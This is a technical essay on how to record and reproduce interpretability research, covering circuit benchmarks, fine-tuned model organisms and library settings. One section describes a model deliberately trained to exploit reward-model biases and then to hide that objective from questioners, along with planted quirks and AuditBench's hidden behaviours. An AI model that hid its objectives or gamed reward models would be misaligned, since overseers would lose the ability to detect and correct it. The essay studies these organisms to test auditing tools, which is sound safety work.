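*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tracr's models are poor stand-ins for trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share the same space, whereas many features seem to share the same space in trained networks. A tool for finding circuits might do well on a Tracr model just by discarding the zeros.

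Gupta and colleagues used gradient descent to train 86 small transformers, each with a known circuit. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs. The other circuit chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and is a simplified version of one that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2.

The training method uses interchange interventions, in which the software runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and node A of the network should hold 3x. For an input of 1, the output should be 5. If the software gives A the value it would have for an input of 4, the output should become 12 + 2 = 14. Training penalizes the network when its output differs from the program's output after the same replacement.

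That test can miss other nodes that affect the output. Suppose the network also has node B, which holds x, and node C, which holds −x, and adds everything together. B and C cancel out, so the network passes. But replacing B alone gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 instead of 5. InterpBench's stricter method also makes replacements in these spare nodes and penalizes any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until the models passed both tests on all the validation data. Training a model usually took 1 to 8 hours on one GPU.

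They then used the models to compare tools that search for circuits. ACDC, which removes connections that don't matter, clearly beat node subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although the difference had been much less clear in an earlier comparison without known circuits. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but an improved version was competitive with ACDC.

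These models are limited as tests of interpretability tools. The spare nodes don't affect the output on inputs from the task, but they might on other inputs. Each model performs only one task, so it has too few features to be a good test of SAEs. In the name-completion model, each step of the circuit occupies a whole layer, so the model can't be used to test whether a tool finds the right head within a layer.

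For these models, the most important record is the map from program steps to components. InterpBench assigns each of a program's attention heads to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, so without the map, a user would have a small transformer with an unknown circuit. The developers publish the circuit's labels with the weights and a metadata file containing each task's training settings.

| Type of model | What the builders know | What they don't know |
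|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Every step of the computation and its location | Whether a tool that works here also works on trained weights |
| InterpBench | Which component carries out each step, for inputs from the task | How training arranged the numbers inside that component |
| Fine-tuned model organism | The training data and the intended behaviour | Where the behaviour is, how it works, and what else the model learned |

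### Planting a behaviour

In early 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct so that other researchers could study it. They trained it in three stages:

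1. They fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing supposed biases in reward models, such as a liking for unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations.
2. They had the model write several answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how many relevant biases it exploited. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to favour the high scorers over the low ones.
3. They had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, try to make the model confess. A second round of DPO then favoured answers that concealed the objective over answers that revealed it.

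To check that the model had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits, the team left five biases out of the second stage of training. The model had read about these five in the documents, but the preference data never rewarded them. The team wrote 100 prompts for each of these biases and for each of five others from the 46 rewarded ones, then asked a language model to judge the answers. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers alone generalized less well.

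Confessions fell to almost zero after the third stage, even when the questioner knew the secret. The test used the same questioning method that had produced the training data, so it partly measured resistance to familiar attacks. But two other methods also failed. One has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other has it continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant. In the original model, these had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. The replica is therefore harder to expose with these methods, and a paper should state which of the two models it used.

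Sheshadri and colleagues also found an SAE feature, number 30277, that activates where the model exploits a bias and where the training documents describe one. The SAE came from the original Llama, so it wasn't specifically trained on the planted behaviour. But the team found the feature by searching activations on prompts from its own preference data, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. The team did not run an auditing game and is unsure whether the feature would have helped in one.

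The release includes the model's weights, training datasets and interpretability tools, according to *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, an independent follow-up. It also includes three adapters, one for each training stage. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained here with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged.

These extra checkpoints have already been useful. The follow-up compared concealing answers with confessing ones and found 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment. A comparison with the original Llama showed that training had created some of these features and only strengthened others, which reflected existing patterns of language. With only the finished model, a researcher could easily have attributed all 43 to the hidden objective. *When are concealment features learned* then used the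 three adapters to trace four of the features through training.

### One behaviour, seven training methods

*The Model Organism Lottery* tests how much the training method affects whether interpretability tools can find a planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues planted three quirks: the false cake facts, the preference for Italian food and the submarines in military contexts. They trained models on example conversations, on documents that indirectly express the quirk, or with DPO. Each method had one version with only quirk data and another with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. These six "post-hoc" variants start from a finished model. For the seventh, integrated DPO, the team repeated one of OLMo's original training stages with the quirk in less than 2.5% of its preference pairs.

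The first version of the paper, from July 2026, covers 54 models, built on OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B. The current version covers 61 models, plus 96 that learned their quirk from another model's answers.

A tool might find one model's quirk more easily simply because that model shows it more often. To avoid this, the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all variants with a given quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. The rates were roughly 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines, with the document-trained cake models somewhat lower. They then tried four tools:

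- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Activation steering, which adds the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations while the model writes, to exaggerate whatever fine-tuning changed.
- The logit lens, which converts activations partway through the network directly into probabilities for tokens.
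- SAEs, available only for Gemma.

To test the oracles and steering, another language model had to guess the quirk from the tool's output without knowing what to look for. The test for the logit lens and SAEs was easier because the judge knew the quirk and looked for related words or features.

The submarine models show how large the differences can be. The table's logit-lens score is the average probability of submarine-related words at each model's best layer. Like the team's main results, the table leaves out the models trained on documents, because those models often revealed the quirk in ordinary samples of their writing.

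| Training method | Answers with the quirk | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo, no quirk training | 20.7% | — |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often than the model trained only on quirk conversations, but its score is about 20 times lower. After the team excluded scores too low to distinguish from noise, the ratio between the scores of the easiest and hardest variants with the same quirk ranged from 1.2 to 20.4 across the oracles, steering and logit lens.

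Integrated DPO scored lowest or nearly lowest with oracles and steering for every quirk, but the logit lens gave a different result for Italian food. The rankings were otherwise hard to predict. Adding unrelated data made the quirk harder for oracles to find in four cases and easier in two. Replacing the submarine training data with synthetic data made the quirk consistently harder to find. The training methods ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma in only two of the four comparisons.

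SAEs performed worst. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the noise level, and only barely (0.062 against 0.057). All five submarine models scored above it on military prompts that didn't mention submarines, but an auditor would have to suspect a military quirk before choosing those prompts. The team used one SAE at one layer of a 1B model, so the result may not apply to SAEs in general.

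Matching the models' behaviour meant letting dataset size and learning rate vary. The integrated Italian-food model was trained on 378,301 pairs, while the documents-only version was trained on 224 examples at ten times the learning rate. The study is good evidence that the whole training setup matters, but it can't fully separate the effect of the training method from the effects of those two differences.

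The team also retrained the cake models with two other data orders and got similar scores. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools mostly failed on the cake quirk, and scores will naturally be similar across three runs if a tool finds almost nothing in any of them.

### What a successful test shows

Some tools may succeed because narrow fine-tuning, which uses data about only one subject, leaves an obvious trace. Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after such fine-tuning, in work first released in October 2025 and cited by Szablewski and colleagues. The average difference was often enough to reveal the subject of the training data, even on the first few tokens of random text. Steering with that difference made the model write about the subject.

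A model fine-tuned on thousands of documents about cakes may carry a weak "cake" signal on every input. A tool that detects this signal can usefully identify the subject of the fine-tuning, but it might miss a behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training on varied data. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training set largely removed the signal. Even one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk made it consistently harder to find. The *Lottery* results cast doubt on how reliable this effect is, since some of its models became easier to interpret when trained on equal amounts of quirk and unrelated data.

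Narrow organisms are still useful as a minimum test. A tool that can't find a strong trace of cakes is unlikely to find subtle deception. However, success on one organism supports a claim only about models trained the same way, and the claim should mention whether the tool had the original model for comparison. The best results in the *Lottery* study generally needed the original model, which an auditor may not have, particularly if the behaviour developed early in training.

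The *Lottery* is also limited evidence, because its models are small, its quirks are harmless, and a 70B model that hides an objective might represent it quite differently. *AuditBench* (2026) comes closer to the cases people worry about. It trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. It also used several training methods and found that some models were harder to interpret than others. But according to Szablewski and colleagues, *AuditBench* did not match how often the variants showed a behaviour, so some of that difference may reflect how strong the behaviour was.

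A reasonable benchmark would combine large models and serious behaviours with several training methods at matched strength. Until one exists, finding the hidden behaviour in four of five organisms is weak evidence about how a technique would perform on a deployed model, especially if all five were trained with the same recipe.

### Measuring changes against run-to-run noise

Fine-tuning varies with the seed, as pretraining does, so a change inside one fine-tuned model might be specific to that run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how large such run-specific changes are in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

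They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of calling software functions, using LoRA for 29 steps. For each model, they ran 500 texts and recorded which SAE features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs of features and compared these lists between models. If x pairs in one list are missing from the other, the distance between the two models is

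D = 2x / (10,000 + x).

The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.062 from the original, so fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 pairs. But two models that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, a difference of about 185 pairs. A researcher with a single run could not have known that a rerun could change more than half as many pairs as fine-tuning did.

| Training | Distance from original model | Distance between two runs | Runs farther from the original than any two runs from each other |
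|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0442–0.0452 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 1 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0 of 5 |

The supervised change on Qwen is 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs. That sounds like overwhelming statistical evidence, but the standard deviation comes from six distances between only four runs. Chen and colleagues show that the number of runs limits the strength of the evidence, however large the effect. Suppose the original model were no different from another run. With four runs there would be five models, each equally likely to be the odd one out, so the original would stand apart by chance up to one time in five. For k runs, the smallest possible p-value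 is

p = 1 / (k + 1).

Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes 19 runs. The team later trained 20, and all 20 were farther from the original than any two were from each other, which gives p ≤ 1/21. Comparing two training methods takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, each of the four supervised runs had moved farther than any of the four DPO runs, which would happen by chance at most one time in 35.

The results for DPO and reinforcement learning don't rule out changes to the model. The reinforcement-learning runs got much better at the task, and a change shared by all the runs could still be too small for this measure to detect. The supervised result doesn't identify a mechanism, since a planned test of whether the changed features mattered specifically to the fine-tuned model gave mixed results. The training data were also narrow, so the signature may be the same kind of trace that Minder and colleagues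 found.

In an earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues found that the number of DPO runs outside the noise range rose from zero to two to four as training continued, and concluded that the effect depended on the amount of training. But they had built some of the feature lists on a different type of GPU. When they rebuilt all the lists on one type, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim. They could correct the mistake because they still had most of the checkpoints, and they now record the GPU and library versions for every rebuild.

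#### The record attached to each result

For the four supervised Qwen runs, each result file identifies the checkpoint and records the training seed, the adapter and optimizer settings, and the job number. It also includes SHA-256 hashes of the data file, the training script, and the script that sets the seeds. Someone who starts with only the result file can use these hashes to check whether they have the right scripts and data.

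Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their DPO results lack the full training record because they wrote that trainer later. They also acknowledge that the public release doesn't include the model checkpoints or software environments, and that one reinforcement-learning checkpoint no longer exists.

Recording only "seed: 0" would hide two problems with how these runs were seeded. An adapter starts with random weights, but in the original supervised run the software created the adapter before setting the seed. The seed therefore controlled only the data order, and nobody can now recreate that run's starting point. The main DPO runs used different starting adapters but the same data order, so the variation among them understates how much full reruns would vary.

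Even with the correct seed, retraining may not reproduce the same model. When the team trained one DPO model twice on the same machine with the same seed and data, the runs matched for five steps and then diverged. Developers should therefore publish the adapter as well as the training recipe.

### A minimum record

The table lists what another laboratory needs to know about a fine-tuned model organism. The last column gives this information for the Llama 3.3 70B replication. "Missing" means that an item is absent from the main text of the replication's announcement, though the appendices or model cards may include it.

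| Record | What to write down | Auditing-game replication |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Repository and full commit hash | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Missing: commit |
| Training data | Every dataset, how the team made it, and a content hash | Datasets released, method described. Missing: hashes |
| Method | Each stage in order, with its objective, learning rate, batch size and number of steps | Mostly complete. Missing: number of steps, DPO strength setting |
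| Adapter | Rank, scaling, layers affected, and how to combine the stages | Rank 256, with the stages added together. Missing: scaling, layers |
| Data order | The order in each stage, or the code and seed that produce it | Missing |
| Seeds | Separate seeds for the adapter, the data order and any generated data | Missing |
| Behaviour | How often it occurs on relevant and irrelevant prompts, before and after training, and how often the judge is wrong | Ten biases tested, plus attempts to get confessions. Missing: irrelevant prompts, judge's error rate |
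| General ability | Standard benchmark scores before and after | Missing |
| Matched controls | The original model, other seeds, and a model given similar training without the behaviour | Partial: original model and one adapter per stage |

The announcement also gives two totals for the biases, 52 where it describes the documents and 51 where it divides the biases into 46 for training and five for testing. One bias may have been dropped between stages, or one number may be an error. A list of the biases and the stages that used each one would show which.

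The adapter entry needs to include which training stages the file covers. Sheshadri and colleagues froze each stage's adapter before training the next, then added them together. If the file for the third stage contains only that stage's adapter, loading it alone would give a model that never learned the objective it is supposed to hide. The file's rank can help a user tell which adapters it contains, since three rank-256 adapters added together can have a rank of up to 768.

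Behaviour rates need a baseline. The original OLMo already mentioned submarines in about a fifth of its answers to military prompts, so a rate of 77% after training is an increase of about 57 points. The judge also needs checking. Szablewski and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 labelled examples for each quirk. Its accuracy was 99% for cakes and submarines but 89% for Italian food, where deciding what counts as a preference is more subjective.

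Testing general ability also helps catch damage from fine-tuning, which a tool may detect instead of the planted behaviour. A record that gave only the quirk rate would have made one of the distilled Italian-food models look successful. It showed its quirk more often than the model it learned from, but Szablewski and colleagues excluded it because its writing was incoherent.

The most useful missing control for the Llama replication would be a model trained through the same three stages on harmless material. The documents could describe something unrelated to reward models, and the preference pairs could favour ordinary good answers. If an auditing tool also reported a hidden objective in that model, its success on the organism would be little evidence that the tool works. Training the control would take about as much compute as training the organism, so developers should plan for it from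 the start.

Other laboratories can fill some of the remaining gaps by hashing the released datasets and running standard benchmarks on the weights. Only the developers can supply the seeds, the data order and the exact commit of the base model, if they recorded them.

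## Recording an analysis so that another laboratory can repeat it

Two laboratories can download the same model, check its hashes and still get different results if they use different prompts, software settings or operations on the model's activations. Papers often leave out some of these details because the software set them by default and the researchers never had to think about them.

### Choices between loading and result

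Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. One prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy the false statement and answer "Google". The team looked for the attention heads that determine which answer the model gives, then changed how strongly those heads attended to the false answer. Anyone repeating this experiment has to make the choices below.

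| Choice | How two laboratories can differ |
|---|---|
| Model revision | One pins a commit, and the other downloads whatever "main" holds that day |
| Tokenizer and start token | One adds a start token, which moves every word along by one position |
| Numerical precision | One uses 32-bit numbers and the other 16-bit |
| Attention implementation | Fast versions often never store the attention weights, so an experiment that edits them needs a slower version, which rounds differently |
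| Prompts | They word, filter or shorten the prompts differently |
| Ablation method | One sets a head's output to zero, and the other replaces it with an average |
| Metric | One counts answers, and the other averages a score |
| Random choices | They draw different prompts, replacement activations or generated text |

Precision and the attention implementation usually matter least, because they mostly change rounding. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, since a tiny error can send a token to a different sub-network, as TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains. Ortu's team and a group that later repeated the experiment both used TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and changing activations.

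The library's defaults affect several rows of the table. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the reference page for the current loader, explains that a user can request a Pythia checkpoint by its step number. The software turns that number into a branch name, but EleutherAI can move a branch, so supplying a commit hash is safer. The loader also adds a start token by default when it runs a model on text, even if the model's developers never used one. Its text-generation function ignores this setting, so a researcher may read activations from one sequence of tokens and generate answers from another. That function also samples randomly unless the user turns sampling off.

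Parra found a similar mismatch in the study of models trained on English and code. Of 1,317 story passages, 417 exceeded the models' 1,024-token limit. One analysis kept the end of each passage, as intended, but another kept the beginning. Because each passage extended an earlier one, keeping the beginning made 411 of the shortened passages identical to an earlier passage. The second analysis found almost no match between any model and the brain recordings, and Parra rightly declined to interpret that result.

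Different procedures called "ablation" can also give different results. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Their score was the right name's logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) minus the wrong name's logit. When they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a corrupted prompt, replacing each of the three heads named in the original study lowered the score the most. But when they replaced all three outputs with averages, the score barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. Other heads may have compensated. If a paper reported only "we ablated the heads", readers could not tell which result to expect.

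### Reproducing "Competition of Mechanisms"

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the original paper's main experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and extended them to Llama 3.1 8B. The original code was public, but the experiments were on several branches and many scripts needed substantial changes. The README of the original repository, *comp mech*, also misspells "EleutherAI" in the model name that users are meant to enter. The team merged the branches, fixed coding errors that had caused mismatched results, and rewrote the R plotting scripts in Python. The final runs took 57 hours on one H100 GPU, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5.

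The prompts were a bigger problem than the code. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only prompts where the model gives the true answer when nothing contradicts it. If the model doesn't give that answer, there may be no factual recall to compete with copying. Dotsinski and colleagues found that 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts met this condition, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 small prompts did. They pooled the prompts and filtered them again, leaving 10,697 for Pythia and 6,098 for GPT-2.

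| Original claim | GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer is strongest where the prompt states it | Held | Held |
| The true answer is strongest at the subject, such as "iPhone" | Partly held in GPT-2, failed in Pythia | Failed |
| Attention layers affect the outcome more than feedforward layers | Held | Little activity in either until about layer 23 |
| A few attention heads largely decide the outcome | Held | Only one head stood out, and disabling it had little effect |

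The result for subjects probably came from the choice of prompts. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of those products have names that contain the true answer, such as "Honda Aviator". A strong signal at the subject therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact there.

To test the important heads, the team multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five. In GPT-2 small, this raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, but true answers overtook false ones in only three subject categories, including vehicles and computers. In Llama, boosting two heads or switching off the strongest opposing head raised the share only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that Llama may spread the work over more heads, or that their method for finding heads may work poorly on it. Llama also differs from Pythia in its architecture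 and training data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any one difference is responsible.

The team calls this multiplication "ablation", though it strengthens a connection, so someone who took the word literally and switched the heads off would do nearly the opposite. The two GPT-2 heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero), appear to work by suppressing the copied answer. In the name study that Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated, the same two heads work against the correct name, which the model also has to copy from the prompt. Such similarities between studies are much easier to notice when people study the same model.

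Changing the prompt had as much effect as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2's share of true answers was 50% with no intervention. They report 94% after boosting the heads, but that percentage leaves out 1,403 prompts where the model gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Across all 4,329 prompts, the share is 64%. Both figures are correct, so without the published counts, a second laboratory could easily compute a different one from the first.

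*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, another reproduction from 2025, also supports the original claims about attention layers and specialized heads in GPT-2. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* tried to reconcile the findings with two related papers. The results on GPT-2 now have better support than most circuit claims, although all these studies started from the same experiment and may share its weaknesses.

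### How a library can change the weights

Researchers using TransformerLens may be studying weights that differ from the ones they downloaded. The library can rewrite the weights so that the model gives the same probabilities, up to rounding, but has internal values that are easier to interpret.

Most of the rewriting concerns layer normalization. In models like GPT-2 and Pythia, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Before another part of the model uses this vector, layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The next step is usually multiplication by a weight matrix, so the library can multiply the scale into that matrix in advance, which is called folding. It can also centre weights by subtracting their mean, which is harmless where a later step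 would remove the mean's effect anyway.

Suppose the residual stream at the end of a tiny model is (3, 1), and the learned scale is (2, 0.5) with no offset. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalization gives (1, −1), and scaling gives (2, −0.5). The output matrix has weights (1, 2) for "Apple" and (3, 4) for "Google". The logits are therefore

Apple: 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1

Google: 3 × 2 + 4 × (−0.5) = 4

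Folding changes the output weights to (2, 1) and (6, 2). Centring the output matrix subtracts their average, (4, 1.5), which leaves (−2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5). Centring the weights that write to the residual stream turns (3, 1) into (1, −1).

| Value | Original weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Length of that vector | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Output of layer normalization | (2, −0.5) | (1, −1) |
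| Logits for Apple and Google | 1 and 4 | −1.5 and 1.5 |
| Google's logit minus Apple's | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of Google | 95% | 95% |
| Difference if a researcher skips layer normalization | 8 | 3 |

The last row shows why the choice of weights matters for the logit lens, which Dotsinski and colleagues describe as multiplying the residual stream directly by the output matrix. With the original weights, this leaves out the learned scale and gives 8 instead of 3. With the processed weights, the matrix already includes the scale, so the result is 3. Both calculations leave out the division by the standard deviation, but that is 1 here. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for this kind of analysis and the original weights for matching Hugging Face's logits.

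#### Interventions can break the equivalence

Processed and original weights give the same probabilities when the model runs without intervention, but an intervention can make them differ. Each attention head multiplies its attention weights by value vectors, which include a constant part called the value bias. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so the bias contributes the same amount each time. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library relies on this to move the bias out of the heads and into the layer's output.

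Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "Google" and 0.4 to other words, and its value bias is 1. The bias normally contributes 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If a researcher multiplies the attention to "Google" by five, the attention adds up to 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. The bias then contributes 3.4 with the original weights, but still 1 with the processed weights, because the library has already moved the bias to where attention doesn't scale it.

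The same intervention can therefore have different effects in the two versions of the model. Setting a head's output to zero is a similar case, because it removes the value bias from the original model but not from the processed one. I haven't seen anyone measure how much this matters in Pythia, but running the experiment with value-bias folding on and off would be an easy way to check.

#### The current behaviour

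The older loader, HookedTransformer, processes the weights by default. The new one, TransformerBridge, keeps the original weights, as Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the April announcement of the new version. To get the old behaviour, users have to call "enable_compatibility_mode". They should call it only once, because a second call repeats the centring, and only reloading the model undoes it. Existing scripts can still use the older loader throughout version 3, so two people with the same version of the library can have different weights for the same model.

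Another laboratory also needs to know exactly where in the model an activation was read or changed. A hook point is a named place where the software can read or change activations. TransformerLens has renamed "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre" to "blocks.0.hook_in", although the old name still works. The same name can also refer to different places in different architectures. In OLMo 2, for example, some hooks that usually read the input to attention read the residual stream after attention.

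The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent, which is another reason to record the exact library version. The migration guide lists the option for setting the context length as removed, but the reference page for the current loader includes it. The older loader could also override a model's own settings. In a comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a user shared code that resets a normalization constant by hand because TransformerLens overwrites it.

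### Records for sparse autoencoders

An SAE depends on all of these choices because it is trained on activations from one place in one version of a model. A feature number identifies a feature only within a single SAE, so feature 1466 in one has no connection with feature 1466 in another. Even SAEs that differ only in their seed can share fewer than a third of their features.

| Record | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
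|---|---|---|
| Model | Repository, commit hash and weight processing | The SAE receives activations from a different model |
| Location | Layer and full hook-point name | It reads the input to a layer instead of the output |
| Activation data | Dataset hash, number of tokens, sequence length, and whether start tokens were included | Features look rare or common because the text is different |
| Normalization | Any centring or rescaling of activations, with the actual numbers | Every input is too large, and features activate when they shouldn't |
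| Training | Code commit, SAE design, hyperparameters and seed | Nobody can train a comparable SAE |
| Version | Release name, SAE identifier and file hash | The same feature number refers to something else |
| Quality | Reconstruction error and average number of active features on a fixed text | A second laboratory can't tell whether the SAE is working properly |

Applying an SAE to the wrong checkpoint doesn't usually cause an error message, because the vectors still have the right number of dimensions. Suppose that at step 143,000 a model represents "California" as (4, 0). The SAE has a feature labelled "California" that points along the first axis, and its activation is 4. At step 100,000, the model represents the same concept as (2, 3.46), which has the same magnitude but is at an angle of 60 degrees to that axis. The feature's activation is then only 2. A researcher might conclude that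 the model's concept of California grew stronger between the two steps, when only its direction changed.

If this SAE has no other feature, it also misses three-quarters of the vector's squared length, so checking the reconstruction error would reveal the problem. But if a second feature, labelled "legal text", points along the other axis, the SAE reconstructs the vector perfectly while its labels wrongly indicate that a sentence about California is mostly about law. A low reconstruction error is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that the labels are still correct. The researcher should also check a few labels on the new checkpoint by finding the text that activates those features most, or train a new SAE on that checkpoint.

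For the steering example in *MURANO*, Bayat Makou and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B Instruct with an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2. Google trained the collection's 2B SAEs on the base model. The features may well carry over because the two models are closely related, but this needs to be tested and recorded.

The same example shows what a steering record needs. The team ranked features by their activation on the word "California" in six sentences. They chose feature 1466, whose direction most favoured versions of "California" as the next word. They then scaled its vector to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it at layer 20 while the model wrote. A report of this steering would be nearly useless without the strength. At a strength of 420, two of the answers they display contain broken or repeated word fragments. At 2,000, all four answers collapsed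 into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

### Tools that help

MURANO is an open-source framework that arranges an analysis as a series of steps, such as loading prompts, recording activations and changing an attention head. Each step declares the named results it needs and produces, so the software can catch a missing input before running that step. MURANO also gives components standard addresses, such as "L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1" for the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. This avoids many mistakes researchers make when moving results between libraries by hand.

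Bayat Makou and colleagues also used MURANO to repeat part of a study that changed whether Llama 2 13B treats a statement as true. On a scale where 1 means the change closes the whole gap between true and false statements, they got 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. Their accuracies for simple classifiers trained on the activations differed more from the original, by up to 10.5 percentage points. They don't claim to have shown that MURANO makes research more reproducible. One of their published code examples loads "gpt2" by name, so users still have to pin the model themselves. The save function also skips results in formats it doesn't recognize, usually with a warning, so users may want to check what it saved.

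NNsight stores an experiment as an *intervention graph*, which lists the activations to read, the calculations to do and the values to put back into the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the graph so that researchers can save it, track its versions and send it to NDIF, their shared service for large models. In their example, setting three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie". Another laboratory could repeat the experiment by sending NDIF the same graph.

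Sharing a service removes many accidental differences between laboratories, but it also makes the check less independent. If the service has loaded the wrong model revision, both laboratories will get the same wrong answer. They should record the date, the revision and the server's software versions, and repeat at least a few prompts on a separate copy of the model.

A clear release statement can help as much as software. Parra describes three levels of reproduction, which correspond to recomputing, re-running and retraining. Anyone can recompute every reported statistic from the saved results in minutes on an ordinary processor. Re-running the analysis requires the models, a GPU and the brain data. For retraining, comparable runs took 10 to 11 hours per model on one A40 GPU, plus 1.5 to 6 hours to tokenize the text.

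Parra also states that only the seed-42 models are public, not the checkpoints for seeds 43 to 46. An outside group can therefore rerun the analysis on 5 of the 25 trained models. Training replacements for the other 20 would take roughly 230 to 340 hours at those rates. The seed-42 models were also trained on differently prepared text and have no surviving logs, so they were the least suitable to release alone. But readers can work out these limits before they start, which is much better than a vague promise that the code and models are available.

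### An example record

The table gives a record for a new run of the attention experiment on Pythia 6.9B. The heads and the multiplier come from the published work, and the other settings are reasonable choices. The laboratory has to fill in the hashes, versions and counts from its own files.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Multiplying three heads' attention to the false answer by 5 makes true answers more common |
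| Result that would count against it | No increase, or an equal increase with randomly chosen heads |
| Model | EleutherAI/pythia-6.9b, final checkpoint (step 143,000); full commit hash; SHA-256 hash of each weight file; file format loaded |
| Tokenizer | Same commit; file hash; no start token, with a second full run that adds token 0 |
| Software | Exact versions of TransformerLens, Transformers, PyTorch, CUDA and the GPU driver; commit hash of the analysis code |
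| Loader and weights | TransformerBridge; "enable_compatibility_mode" called once with default settings; a second run with value-bias folding off |
| Precision | 32-bit weights and activations; reduced-precision multiplication (TF32) off |
| Attention | "Eager" implementation; attention changed after the model has converted it to weights that add up to 1, and not rescaled afterwards |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU; 10 prompts per batch; only prompts of equal length together, so no padding |
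| Prompts | 10,697 prompts from the 2025 reproduction; file hash; an ID for each prompt; full filtering rule |
| Answers | One token each, with the space before the word included; both token numbers saved |
| Intervention | Heads L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, counting from zero; from the last token to the false answer in the first sentence; all three at once; multiplier 5 |
| Controls | Multiplier 1, which should change nothing; 20 random sets of three other heads from the same layers |
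| Main metric | Prompts where the true answer has the highest logit of all tokens, divided by all prompts |
| Second metric | Average logit of the true answer minus that of the false answer |
| Random choices | Seed 0 for choosing control heads; no text sampling |
| Derived artifacts | None; an SAE would need its own record |
| Saved results | For each prompt and condition: token numbers, top answer, both answers' logits and log-probabilities, and the three heads' attention weights; file hash |
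| Reported results | Number of true, false and other answers in every condition |
| Exclusions and changes | Every prompt removed after the run began, every failed run, and every change to the plan, with reasons |

A second laboratory should start with the quickest checks and stop at the first mismatch, since an early error will affect everything after it.

1. **Recompute the reported numbers from the saved results.** This takes minutes and would catch a percentage that leaves out some of the prompts.
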